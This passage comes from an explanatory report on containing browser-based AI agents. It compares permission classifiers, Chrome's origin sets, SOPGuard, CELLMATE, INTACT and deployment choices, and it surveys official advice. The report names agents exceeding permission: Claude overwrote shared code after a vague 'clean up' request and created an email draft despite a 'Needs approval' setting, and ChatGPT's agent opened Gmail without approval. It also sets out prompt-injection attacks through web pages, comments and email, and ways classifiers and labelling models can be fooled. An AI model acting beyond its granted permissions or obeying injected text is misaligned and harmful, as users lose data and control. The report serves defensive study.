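The classifier can also mistake a vague request for consent. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. In one case, the user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite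 the shared record of the code. In webmail, it might similarly treat a request to "deal with the contract" as permission to forward it.

Two models can also make the same mistake. Anthropic tries to prevent this in Claude Code by showing the classifier only the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. The classifier doesn't see Claude's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages Claude has read, which might contain hostile instructions. An attacker who fools Claude with a web page therefore can't use the same text to fool the classifier directly.

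This separation seems weaker in the browser, where the automated check can see the latest screenshot. The screenshot is useful because a click at a certain point on the screen means little without it, but it may include the attacker's text. If a page labels a button "Save" when it actually shares a document with everyone, the label could mislead both models. It might mislead a person too, but a person might also notice that the page looked wrong.

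Automatic approval can also be hard for users to see. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude's chat service, they set a permission to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to prevent this except by blocking the tool. In Cowork, they couldn't withdraw a session's access to a folder once they had granted it. Automatic approval is easier to see in Claude in Chrome, where a menu shows the current mode and lets the user change it.

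The user remains responsible for every message, purchase and other action Claude takes in the browser, according to Anthropic's safety guide. With automatic approval, that includes actions the user never saw.

### Predicting what a user would allow

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what each user would decide, instead of judging whether an action was safe. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, according to the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*.

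One study recruited 205 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 203. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided which data it could share with tools such as a travel booking service or a tax program. They could allow or refuse each request, either once or permanently. In a quarter of the permission questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

Participants' choices varied with the subject of the task and the kind of data requested. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance, and they withheld passport information 54% of the time, though many tasks needed it. Older participants were less likely to give permanent permission, while those who used AI more were more willing to share.

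Participants shared unnecessary data about 38% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary, and about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that many people trust an agent even when it is wrong. An attacker who gives a convincing reason for wanting a document could exploit the same trust.

The prediction system gave a language model the user's earlier decisions, some personal details and the choices of people with similar preferences. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate, but they covered just 25.9% of requests, so the user would have had to decide the rest.

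Without earlier decisions from the user, accuracy was 66.9%. Participants had agreed to share in 69% of the test decisions, so a system that always answered "yes" would have scored slightly higher, but it would also have shared everything the users wanted to keep private. Decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised accuracy to 77.7%.

Wu and colleagues' test was easier than real use in one important way, because it included only permanent answers. On average, participants gave permanent answers to fewer than half of the requests. For the rest, they wanted the assistant to ask again next time, much as Yan's participants did. The system also did poorly on some of the data a browser agent would need most. It was right only 59.1% of the time for payment details, and most of its errors were refusals when the user would have agreed.

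A system that predicted users' decisions perfectly wouldn't necessarily be safe, because it would repeat their mistakes. Almost all the participants shared unnecessary data at least once. Such a system might still suit routine choices, such as whether to give a restaurant site the user's phone number.

### Prompts when nobody is watching

A permission prompt is most useful when the user can see the page the agent is acting on. With an in-browser agent, the user is often at the computer and can check a message's recipient before allowing the agent to send it. A user who answers from a phone while the agent runs in the cloud may see only the agent's description of the proposed action. If a hostile page has misled the agent, that description may be misleading too. The same applies to a locally isolated agent when the user is away from the computer.

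If nobody answers a permission prompt, the software has to wait, stop or continue without permission. When Claude Code runs where it can't show prompts, it ends the run after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. This prevents an agent from repeatedly trying to get past the classifier, but the user may come back to unfinished work.

ChatGPT's agent mode continued without asking when Michael and Roesner tested it. They found no way to set permissions for its remote browser, which opened Gmail without approval, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed approval for the same access. ChatGPT Work's newer cloud browser asks by default before opening a new site, so a task left running overnight may stop at the second website. If the user approves their webmail site in advance to avoid this, the agent can work through the night, but nobody will be watching which messages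 it forwards.

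## Can the browser limit which sites an agent reads and combines?

Some limits work even when no user is there to answer a permission prompt. If software outside the model controls which websites' content the model sees and where the agent can send it, a hostile page that misleads the model may still fail to get the data out. The same-origin policy restricts scripts in this way, and several groups have tried to extend it to agents. This is difficult because people want agents to carry information from one site to another, and a rule has to distinguish those transfers from theft.

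Suppose a user asks an agent to read a lasagne recipe on one site and put the ingredients in a cart at an online shop where the user is signed in. The agent has to carry the list of ingredients from one origin to another. It should not carry the user's home address, which the shop displays, back to the recipe site, and a hostile comment under the recipe should not be able to send it to the user's webmail.

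### Chrome's origin sets

Google's design for Chrome, which Parker described in December 2025, sorts the websites in a task into two groups called Agent Origin Sets. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and it can also click and type on read-writable origins. In the recipe task, the recipe site would be read-only and the shop read-writable.

A task would run as follows:

1. The planner, the Gemini model that chooses each action, proposes a site to visit.
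2. A gating function checks whether the site is relevant to the user's request. If it is, Chrome adds the site to one of the sets.
3. Chrome loads the page but withholds any frame whose origin is in neither set, such as an unrelated advertisement.
4. The planner reads the page and proposes an action, and a separate model called the User Alignment Critic approves or rejects it.
5. If the action opens a web address that the planner wrote itself, a fixed check allows only known, public addresses, because an invented one could contain private data.

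If a page sends the browser to a new origin that the planner didn't request, the critic checks that move too. The planner can also use pages that the user has chosen to share, but it can't add an origin to the sets by itself.

The User Alignment Critic is an action classifier that receives only metadata about a proposed action. Like Claude Code's classifier, it never reads the web page. When it rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planner, which tries another plan and can hand control back to the user after repeated failures. Google based the design partly on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research system.

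Keeping the critic away from web pages also prevents it from reading the recipe. It could reject an attempt to open the user's bank site. But if a hostile comment made the planner add an expensive bottle of truffle oil to the cart, the critic couldn't check whether the recipe called for it.

Chrome's code enforces the sets, but the design also relies on a model, a variant of the critic, to check new sites, and that model can be wrong. Its task is easier than the planner's because it only judges whether a site fits the request and doesn't read the attacker's text while doing so.

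### What Chrome has released

Google first released only part of the design. According to Parker, this version tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them. It restricted where the agent could act but had no separate list of what it could read. This is consistent with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests in early 2026, in which Chrome with Gemini read a frame from another origin. Auto browse had launched on January 28, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

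In a version of Chromium's source code (Chromium, 2025) available by June 2026, a gate on the agent's moves between origins, a blocklist and a prompt before sensitive sites are all on by default. A further check, which would confirm each move to a new origin, is off by default. According to comments in the code, it can ask either Google's server or the user. Chromium also has an option to hide other sites' frames in screenshots, but it belongs to a screenshot method that is off by default.

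With those settings, Chrome would check a visit to a bank but apparently wouldn't check whether an ordinary new site was related to the recipe. Google can override the defaults for some or all users, so the code doesn't show which settings a particular user has. In describing Chrome for businesses, Google Cloud presents the critic as part of auto browse and says Google is "extending" site isolation to limit agents to relevant origins. There is good evidence that Chrome restricts where its agent goes, but much less that it enforces both sets as Parker described them.

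### Trail of Bits' stricter rule

Trail of Bits proposes a rule that needs no model to judge relevance. The browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation, and the length of the list determines what the agent can request:

- With no origin on the list, the agent can make requests freely.
- With one origin, it can make requests only to that origin.
- With several, it can make no requests at all.

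Each attached file counts as a separate origin. A web search counts as several origins because its results come from many sites, so the agent can search only while the list is empty.

The reasoning is that once a model has read text from two sites, nobody can tell which one influenced its next action, so the rule assumes that either could have. An attacker's text can't override the browser's rule, but the recipe task fails as soon as the agent tries to leave the recipe site.

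| Step in the recipe task | Chrome's full design | Trail of Bits' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the recipe | Allowed | Allowed |
| Open the shop and search for the ingredients | Allowed if the gating function accepts the shop | Blocked, because the recipe site is already on the list |
| Open the user's webmail, as a hostile comment instructs | Blocked unless the gating function makes a mistake | Blocked |
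| Post the user's address from the shop under the recipe | Blocked, because the recipe site is read-only | Blocked, because the agent never reaches the shop |
| Add truffle oil that only the hostile comment mentions | Possible, because the critic hasn't seen the recipe | Blocked, because the agent never reaches the shop |

The user could still get the shopping done under Trail of Bits' rule by copying the ingredients into a new conversation and asking the agent to buy them at the shop. The list would then contain only the shop, and the hostile comment would be gone unless the user had copied it too. This is quite safe, but the user has to move the ingredients between sites instead of the agent. Even a task at one shop could fail if the checkout page had a different host name from the product pages, since browsers treat those as different origins.

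Chrome's design disrupts the user less. It adds a check for each new site, and the task fails only if the gating function wrongly rejects the shop. But the user has to trust the gating function's decisions.

Trail of Bits also suggests a simpler short-term measure: running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. In the recipe task, the agent could read the recipe there, then stop at the shop's site so the user can sign in.

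### SOPGuard

Trail of Bits' rule treats everything in the conversation as a possible source of whatever the agent writes. SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS in June 2026, tries to identify which sources the agent actually used.

When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin and stores it in a database. When the agent produces something new from that text, such as a summary or an average, the result inherits the labels of everything that went into it. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, it stops the agent and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

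SOPGuard reduced violations to zero on SOPBench, where BrowserOS had leaked data in many runs. It also stopped the frame leaks that had occurred without an attacker. It had little effect on ordinary work. In tests with three models on four sets of tasks, the largest drop in average score was from 22.0% to 21.2%, within the normal variation between runs. Tasks took 2% to 6% longer.

Those scores measure whether the agent finished the task, not how often it interrupted the user. In the recipe task, every ingredient comes from the recipe site and goes into the shop's search box, so a list of twelve could produce twelve prompts. Each prompt gives the same warning, that data is moving from one origin to another, whether the ingredient is pasta or truffle oil, so a user who has approved eleven is likely to approve the twelfth.

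SOPGuard's weak point is how it decides which labels new text should inherit. Ordinary software can't determine which pages a summary draws on, so SOPGuard uses the agent's own model to choose the labels. Wang and colleagues compared the model's labels with human annotators' labels using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of labels two sets share divided by the number of distinct labels across the two sets. A score of 1 means the sets are identical. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955, even when the data came from ten origins. GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate. Giving every new text the labels of every page in the history, which is close to Trail of Bits' assumption, scored poorly and would have caused many false alarms.

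SOPGuard compares labels using a fixed rule, but an attacker could try to fool the model about the labels as well as the task. For example, hostile text might lead the model to label a stolen booking number as coming from the current page, and SOPGuard would not flag it. Wang and colleagues tried this on 100 cases. Handwritten attacks hardly helped, and attacks that another model refined succeeded slightly more often but took many more attempts. The researchers accept that stronger attacks may exist.

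SOPGuard also checks text that the agent types into pages, but Trail of Bits' attacks often put the stolen data in a web address. A browser would need something like Chrome's check on addresses to guard against those attacks.

### CELLMATE

A rule about origins can allow or block an agent's access to a shopping site, but it can't let the agent fill the cart while stopping it from placing the order. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can do both, and criticises Chrome's two sets of origins as too coarse.

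CELLMATE checks the HTTP requests that a browser sends to a website. A rule about clicks would be hard to write, because a click at the same point on the screen might open an email or delete it, but those two actions send different requests that software can recognise. Blocking particular ways of opening a site doesn't work well either. When the researchers stopped an agent from going directly to Hacker News, a discussion site, it searched for the site and clicked on the result.

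To use CELLMATE, a website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which lists the requests that matter for security and gives each a plain name, such as "ViewCart" or "PlaceOrder". The developers, or someone else the user trusts, then write policies that allow, deny or limit those actions. When the user sets a task, a language model selects the smallest set of policies that will allow the task. The model receives the user's request and the policy descriptions but no web pages. The user confirms the selection, and the permissions stay fixed until the user changes them.

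For the recipe task, CELLMATE could let the agent read the recipe and change the cart but not order anything. A policy can also set a spending limit and count purchases, so a hijacked agent with a $50 limit can't buy two $49 carts. Neither limit would keep the truffle oil out of the cart if the oil was cheap enough.

Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE on GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The permitted tasks were to comment on a reported problem or vote for it. The researchers assumed the attacker had complete control of the agent and wrote 12 scripts that carried out the attacker's goals directly, such as deleting a project or creating an access token. CELLMATE blocked all 12, which confirms that the enforcement works, but every script attempted something the policy prohibited. The researchers left out the Reddit attacks in the benchmark they drew on because most of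 them post harmful comments, and posting comments was part of the permitted task.

Loading a series of GitLab pages took 7.25% longer with 100 entries in the sitemap and 15% longer with 300. The researchers didn't measure how many ordinary tasks an agent could complete under these rules, but their tests of policy selection give some indication. Three models chose exactly the right policies for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of site. For shopping tasks with a limit to fill in, such as a maximum price, they got both the policies and the limit right 81% to 97% of the time. Some mistakes gave the agent too much access and others too little. For a task that involved creating a list and then renaming it, one model allowed only the creation.

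CELLMATE also requires the user to name the websites. It would refuse "buy a coffee maker" because the request doesn't include one, and many people use an agent because they don't yet know which site to buy from.

### INTACT

The systems that rely on origins all assume that a page's origin shows who wrote its contents. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) found that this is often wrong. Websites run scripts from advertisers and other outside companies, and whatever those scripts write into the page takes on the site's origin. Chrome's design would hide an advertisement from the agent if it were in a separate frame on the recipe page, but an advertisement that a script wrote directly into the page would look like part of the recipe site.

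Iqbal recorded which script had created or changed each element (such as a button, link or piece of text) on the front pages of 1,270 popular websites. The browser's usual method attributed an average of 10% of a page's elements to third parties. The true figure, based on the script records, was 22.7%. The usual method missed 90% of the third-party elements that accept typed text, which an attacker would use to collect data.

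Iqbal's system, INTACT, uses these records and also changes how the model reads a page. A conventional agent reads the whole page at once, so a sentence in one place can make it click a button somewhere else. INTACT shows the model one element at a time, with the user's request and a short log of earlier actions that contains no text from the page. The model can propose an action only on that element. Software then checks whether that kind of element supports the proposed action, and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party. If a note on the page contains instructions to click "Delete account", the model can at most try to click the note, which does nothing.

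To test this, Iqbal put attacks into 1,091 of the pages and instructed the model to follow any instructions it found, simulating a model that an attacker had already compromised. A conventional planner followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through, and these could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. Most of those 140 cases involved a fake "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. A user could easily approve that, so protection in these cases depends on the user noticing the attack.

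INTACT would not ask for consent often. In ordinary use, 979 of the 1,091 tasks needed none, and about half of the other 112 involved cookie notices or similar dialogs.

Iqbal reports that INTACT loses function on 3.7% of tasks, but this probably understates the loss. The figure counts the 40 tasks for which a judging model approved the conventional plan and rejected INTACT's. The judge was uncertain about roughly a third of all plans, and among the 611 tasks where it reached a verdict on both plans, the share was 6.5%. Overall, it judged INTACT's plans unsuitable about twice as often as conventional ones, 10% against 4.9%. Nobody carried out the plans, and the same model wrote and judged them. INTACT also can't compare values in different parts of a page, so it would struggle to find the cheapest olive oil.

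INTACT is also slow. Planning a task took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the conventional planner, and cost about twice as much, though still less than half a cent. Iqbal estimates that asking about many elements at once would reduce the time to 12.5 seconds but hasn't built that version.

INTACT's plans contain no data from the page, which prevents a hostile form from collecting the contents of the user's cart. It would also prevent the agent from copying the ingredients in the recipe task. The user would have to put them in the request, as with Trail of Bits' rule.

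### Theft within one site

Rules about origins don't help when the private data and the attacker's text are on the same site. In Trail of Bits' Instagram attack, the agent could send the stolen messages to the attacker through Instagram's own chat. Trail of Bits' rule would allow the request because Instagram would be the only origin in the conversation. Chrome would allow it because Instagram would be in its read-writable set, and SOPGuard would allow it because the labels would match. For the same reason, all three would let an agent copy a private document to a public page on the same site.

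CELLMATE could stop the Instagram theft if the user had asked only for a summary, because the agent would have no permission to send messages. If the user had asked the agent to reply to someone, CELLMATE would let it send a message and wouldn't check the message's contents. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that no permission system of this kind can prevent the misuse of a permitted action.

Sites full of other users' posts are especially hard to protect. INTACT trusts whatever a site's own server delivers, including the comments under a recipe. Showing the model one element at a time would still keep a comment from directing clicks elsewhere on the page. But the agent could follow a link in the comment without asking, because the link would count as the site's own.

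*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes a system that separates trusted from untrusted content within a page. The system hides text the task doesn't need and restricts what the agent can do, without requiring the website to label anything. For example, it could let an agent read a recipe but not its comments. The paper reports that the system greatly reduced successful attacks, including ones adapted to the defence, and that agents could still do their ordinary tasks.

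Iqbal objects that Prismata relies on a language model to work out who wrote each part of the page, and an attacker could exploit any mistakes the model makes. In a similar system called Untrusted Content Masking, one wrongly labelled element raised the attack success rate from zero to 6%. A user who wants the agent to answer the comments also has to let it read them.

### Who has to write the rules

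More precise rules about what an agent can do on a site require more knowledge of that site. Chrome's sets, SOPGuard and INTACT work without any preparation by site owners, while CELLMATE needs a sitemap and policies for each site. Meng and colleagues wrote a GitLab sitemap by hand that covered 51 functions, and someone would have to update it whenever GitLab changed the relevant requests.

They argue that website developers have the knowledge and the motive to do this, and compare it to writing documentation. Iqbal is less optimistic, because websites have been slow to adopt even well-established security measures. A shop might also prefer to keep agents out altogether, as Amazon tried to do with Comet. If a sitemap leaves out an important request, the user is no better protected against that request than before.

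### Who can install them

With an in-browser agent, the browser's maker has the most control. Only Google can make Chrome withhold a frame from its built-in Gemini agent. The maker of an extension agent can add checks to its own product, and anyone with the necessary skill can change an open-source one, as Wang and colleagues did with BrowserOS. Users of Comet or Claude in Chrome can't add SOPGuard themselves.

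CELLMATE is a Chrome extension that works with any agent, so a user or an administrator could install it without the agent maker's help. But its security depends on no other extension interfering with the browser's requests, and BragJack used the kind of permission that allows such interference. Meng and colleagues suggest that administrators use Chrome's management settings to prevent this.

With a cloud-hosted agent, the provider controls the browser, and a customer usually can't install anything in it. A website's published sitemap would have no effect unless the provider enforced it. Companies that build their own agents on rented cloud browsers have more freedom. INTACT controls an unmodified copy of Chromium through standard automation tools, so a developer could use the same approach on a remote browser that supports those tools.

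A locally isolated agent is the easiest to restrict if the user or employer set up its browser. They can install CELLMATE as its only extension, and the rules won't interfere with the user's own browsing. They can also filter traffic outside the browser, where a hijacked agent can't change the filter, but such filters usually have access to too little information to distinguish filling a cart from placing an order. If the isolated browser is part of a vendor's desktop app, as with ChatGPT and Claude Cowork, the user depends on the vendor for anything more precise than a list of allowed sites.

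## Which containment suits which task and deployment model?

Most users and employers can't add their own rules to a vendor's browser, but they can choose which agent gets a task, where it runs and which accounts it can use. *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* suggests three questions for making that choice: whether the task needs a signed-in account, whether that login may leave the user's machine, and whether the work must continue when nobody is at the computer.

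| Signed-in account needed? | May the login leave the machine? | Must work continue unattended? | Deployment model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Doesn't apply | Yes or no | Cloud-hosted agent with no saved logins |
| Yes | Yes or no | No | Locally isolated agent, signed in only where the task requires |
| Yes | No | Yes | Locally isolated agent on a computer that stays on |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Cloud-hosted agent, signed in only where the task requires |

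An office computer that stays on can handle unattended work, although *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* treats the cloud as the only option. Claude Cowork's built-in browser, for example, works whenever the desktop app is open and online. Some tasks without a login also need a browser, though the article argues that a search engine or a programming interface is enough. Those are worth trying first, but some shops show a price only after the visitor has chosen a size or a delivery date.

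The table omits in-browser agents because an agent in a separate browser can do most of the same work with fewer accounts exposed. In-browser agents best suit a short job on a page the user already has open, with the user watching.

An employer that isn't allowed to share payroll records with an outside company can't use a local browser with a remote model either, because the page's contents still go to the model provider.

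### Comparing prices on public sites

A cloud-hosted agent with no saved logins is well suited to searching a dozen shops that might sell washing machines for the cheapest one that fits a 55 cm gap. The agent has no accounts for a hostile page to misuse and no access to files on the user's laptop, and it can keep searching after the user closes the laptop. If a shop blocks visitors from data centres, an empty browser profile on the user's machine is a reasonable substitute.

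The most important control is to keep the session empty. The user should clear logins left over from earlier tasks and disconnect email and file apps, because a hijacked agent could read those too. The user should also make the purchase themselves in their own browser. A list of approved sites is less useful here because the agent's job is to find shops the user doesn't know about and, as Zenity points out, it isn't possible to whitelist the entire web.

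A successful injection could still corrupt the answer. A seller's page might make the agent leave out a cheaper rival or recommend a fake shop. The page could also collect whatever the user wrote in the request, which matters more when a company has included its maximum budget.

The user would notice a false price when they opened the shop's own page. A missing shop is much harder to notice, because nothing in the results points to it. Looking up one or two well-known shops by hand would catch some of these omissions.

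### Entering invoices in a company portal

Suppose a clerk receives 40 supplier invoices a week as PDF files and types them into a portal that has no programming interface. The company should first ask whether it needs an agent. In joint guidance, the Australian government's cybersecurity centre (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand advise organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping steps that add little. If the portal accepts a spreadsheet upload, or an ordinary script can fill in the fields, the company can do the job without an AI agent that a hostile sentence in an invoice could mislead.

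If the company does use an agent, a locally isolated one fits best, on an office computer whose browser is signed in to the portal and nothing else. Three controls matter most:

- The agent has its own portal account, which can save draft invoices but can't approve payments or change suppliers' bank details.
- The browser can open only the portal and its sign-in page.
- A person checks and approves the drafts.

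Some portals have no draft-only role. On those, the agent can fill in the form and leave the clerk to submit it. This is weaker containment, because a hijacked agent would still be using an account that can submit.

ASD's ACSC describes an example of what can happen without such limits. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through it. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

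Even with all three controls, the agent still reads invoices written by outside suppliers. A successful injection could produce a duplicate draft, or one with the wrong amount or a false account number. Comparing the week's total with the invoices would reveal a wrong amount but not a false account number. The person approving the drafts should therefore compare each account number with the one the company already holds for that supplier, not with the one on the invoice, because the false number may have come from there.

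The portal's own log may give an earlier sign. If the agent's account only ever saves drafts, a refused attempt to open the suppliers' bank details page would stand out. Borah also recommends that the applications an agent uses require stronger proof of identity before sensitive actions. This could stop a payment even if the agent's account had too many permissions.

### Sorting an inbox

An inbox holds private data, text from strangers and a way to send messages on one site. Isolating the agent protects the files on the laptop but not the mail. A list of approved sites has to include the webmail site, and rules that separate origins don't restrict what the agent does within it.

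An attacker can also try again by sending another email. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST, the US standards institute, reports tests of five attack goals on an agent that used a Claude model from October 2024. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. Current models resist such attacks far better, so those rates are out of date, but a stranger can still try by email as many times as the spam filter allows.

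NIST also recommends looking at each attack goal separately. In its tests, NIST counted sending a stranger a harmless message and sending them a two-factor login code as one success each, but only the code could give the stranger access to another account.

The safest way to sort an inbox with an AI agent is often to avoid the browser. Some AI services connect to a mail account through separate tools for reading, labelling and sending. If the user blocks the sending tools and turns off web access, the agent can still sort messages but has few ways to get their contents to an attacker. Blocking the sending tools is not enough on its own, because the ShadowLeak attack stole mail by opening a web address.

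If the task has to be done in a browser, the best fit is a locally isolated agent that is signed in to one mailbox while the user is present. The user should approve each action, since permission for all actions on a webmail site may include sending email.

A second mailbox is another useful control. Suppose a landlord receives repair requests and bank statements at the same address. An ordinary mail rule can forward the repair requests to a new mailbox, and the agent signs in only there. A hostile email could then expose tenants' messages but not the bank statements. No other account should use the new mailbox for password resets or login codes.

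A hijacked agent could still delete a message, file an urgent one out of sight or write a misleading summary. It could also leak anything in the mailbox if the user approved the wrong email. The clearest signs would be an unfamiliar message in the sent folder, a new forwarding rule or a notice about a changed setting. The agent might delete such notices, so they should also go to a phone or another email address. Monitoring for suspicious logins wouldn't help because, as Borah points out, the attacker never logs in.

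For a work mailbox full of customer records or contracts, these controls leave too much exposed for unattended sorting in a browser.

### Should organisations allow browser agents at all?

In December 2025, the advisory firm Gartner recommended that companies block AI browsers until they could manage the risks. Some of its reasons did not involve attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. For example, an agent might book the wrong flights, or an employee might have it complete their compulsory security training. Gartner expected agent errors to remain a concern and said that organisations with little tolerance for risk might need to block the browsers for longer. Alger (2025) quotes firmer wording from the same research, that security chiefs must block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future".

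Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) argued that a ban wouldn't keep agents out, because a company can ban Comet and Atlas but not Microsoft, Slack or Zoom, whose workplace products already contain AI agents. That is true, but those agents don't all carry the same risk. An agent confined to Slack can misuse what is in Slack, while one in an employee's everyday browser can use every account signed in there.

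Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 suggested assessing the AI services behind each browser instead of imposing a blanket ban. TechNewsWorld quotes two executives who consider such assessments impractical because vendors don't let customers inspect their models. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security proposed limits that don't depend on understanding the model, such as restricting the sites the browser can reach and the data that can leave it. Menlo Security has a commercial interest in that approach, but administrators can test those limits themselves, unlike a vendor's training methods.

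Gartner doesn't appear to have withdrawn its advice, but the products have changed since. In 2025, a company could block Atlas and Comet as separate programs. Chrome and Edge now have built-in agents, so a company that wants to keep those browsers has to switch off the agent feature instead. In its February 2026 market guide, quoted by Palo Alto Networks (2026), Gartner predicts that by 2029, 30% of enterprises will check and control extensions with secure enterprise browser technology, which lets employers manage browsers more closely.

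The University of Washington researchers who tested seven browsers were just as cautious about individual users. "Browser agents aren't ready for the public," David Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington. He objected to agents having access to a browser that holds the user's email or bank logins, even for fairly knowledgeable users. The price comparison avoids that problem because its browser has no logins.

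Anthropic relied heavily on the low attack success rates it had measured with safeguards on to justify making Claude in Chrome generally available in 2026. The University of Washington tests came before those safeguards, so they don't refute the measured rates. Even so, low rates don't fully address Kohlbrenner's concern about what a user could lose.

Anthropic also lets administrators control both of its browser options, but it turns both on by default for Team plans, and for Enterprise plans unless the company has already switched them off. Organisations with the HIPAA settings are an exception. A company may therefore be allowing browser agents without having decided to.

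### What official bodies advise

Government agencies have mostly recommended narrow use instead of a ban. In joint guidance that NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) dates to May 1, the five countries tell organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access.

By that standard, the price comparison is acceptable, but most work inboxes are not. Invoice entry is borderline because drafts that a person checks could count as low risk, but the invoices may contain confidential prices. The guidance also says that the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Automatic approval in Claude in Chrome does not fit easily with this advice because a model makes many of those decisions, though that model is separate from the agent.

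According to Greenberg, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers an agent "not ready for deployment" if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what the agent does.

Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reported that the NCSC followed this with interim advice on August 20, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. The advice is mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents. It lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept but is more specific about containment. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it says that agents should always run in a sandbox and that the network should block every connection by default where possible. An in-browser agent in an employee's everyday profile would be hard to reconcile with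 either recommendation.

The NCSC also suggests running new agents during office hours at first, and adding nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective. The company with the invoices could easily do this. The NCSC is still working on formal guidance, which will replace the August advice.

In January, NIST (2026) requested information on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents, but the request contains no guidance for employers on whether to allow a particular product.

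### Checking logins and sites

An organisation can start by listing which employees use browser agents and which accounts those agents can reach. The list should include every site where the agent's browser is still logged in, as well as passwords and API keys, because the NCSC counts signed-in sessions as part of an agent's blast radius. An administrator can find these sessions by looking in the browser itself or by checking the active sessions that many websites show in their account settings.

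The organisation can compare its list of approved sites with the sites the task requires. Because Anthropic applies one list to both of its browser options, a site an administrator approves for the isolated browser is also open to the agent in employees' everyday Chrome. An organisation that wants different limits can turn off one of the two browsers.

### Separating the agent's actions from the user's

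An application usually can't tell whether a person or an agent is using a login session. In *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (The Hacker News, 2026), Token, a company that sells identity security for AI agents, describes this problem with an agent it built for its own product. The server couldn't distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's because a session cookie doesn't show who is in control. If an employee lets an agent use her account and it changes a supplier's address in a portal, the portal's log will show that she changed it.

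Token controlled both the agent and the application, so it could make the agent identify itself and record every action, including blocked ones. Google and Microsoft customers can't do this on a portal that someone else runs. Neither Google nor Microsoft describes a way for Chrome or Edge to tell a website that an agent is acting.

Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard for signing an agent's requests, would let a website identify the agent but not the person it is working for. A log would have to record both to show that Maria's agent made the change.

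For now, the most dependable solution is to give the agent its own account, as in the invoice case. If the application allows only one account per employee, the organisation can match entries in the application's log with the agent's own record by time. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents be unable to change logs, because a hijacked agent could otherwise erase the evidence.

### How fast access can be revoked

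According to Turner, the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. In an emergency, this may require cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model, as well as stopping the agent.

Changing an administrator's settings can be too slow when an agent's access has to be cut off quickly. For example, Anthropic says that when a company turns off cookie import in Cowork, the change can take up to an hour to reach a desktop app that is already running. Ending the login session at the website is usually a better first step, because it works wherever the browser runs and even if the agent doesn't respond. Someone then has to look for access that outlasts the session, such as shared files, forwarding rules and applications that the agent has authorised.

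An organisation can test in advance how quickly it can cut off an agent's access. One employee gives the agent a harmless task in the portal, another revokes its access partway through, and they time how long the agent can keep working. If the agent has its own account, the organisation can disable it without locking anyone else out, but if the agent shares Maria's account, revoking its access also signs her out, and people may hesitate to do that while they are unsure whether anything is wrong.
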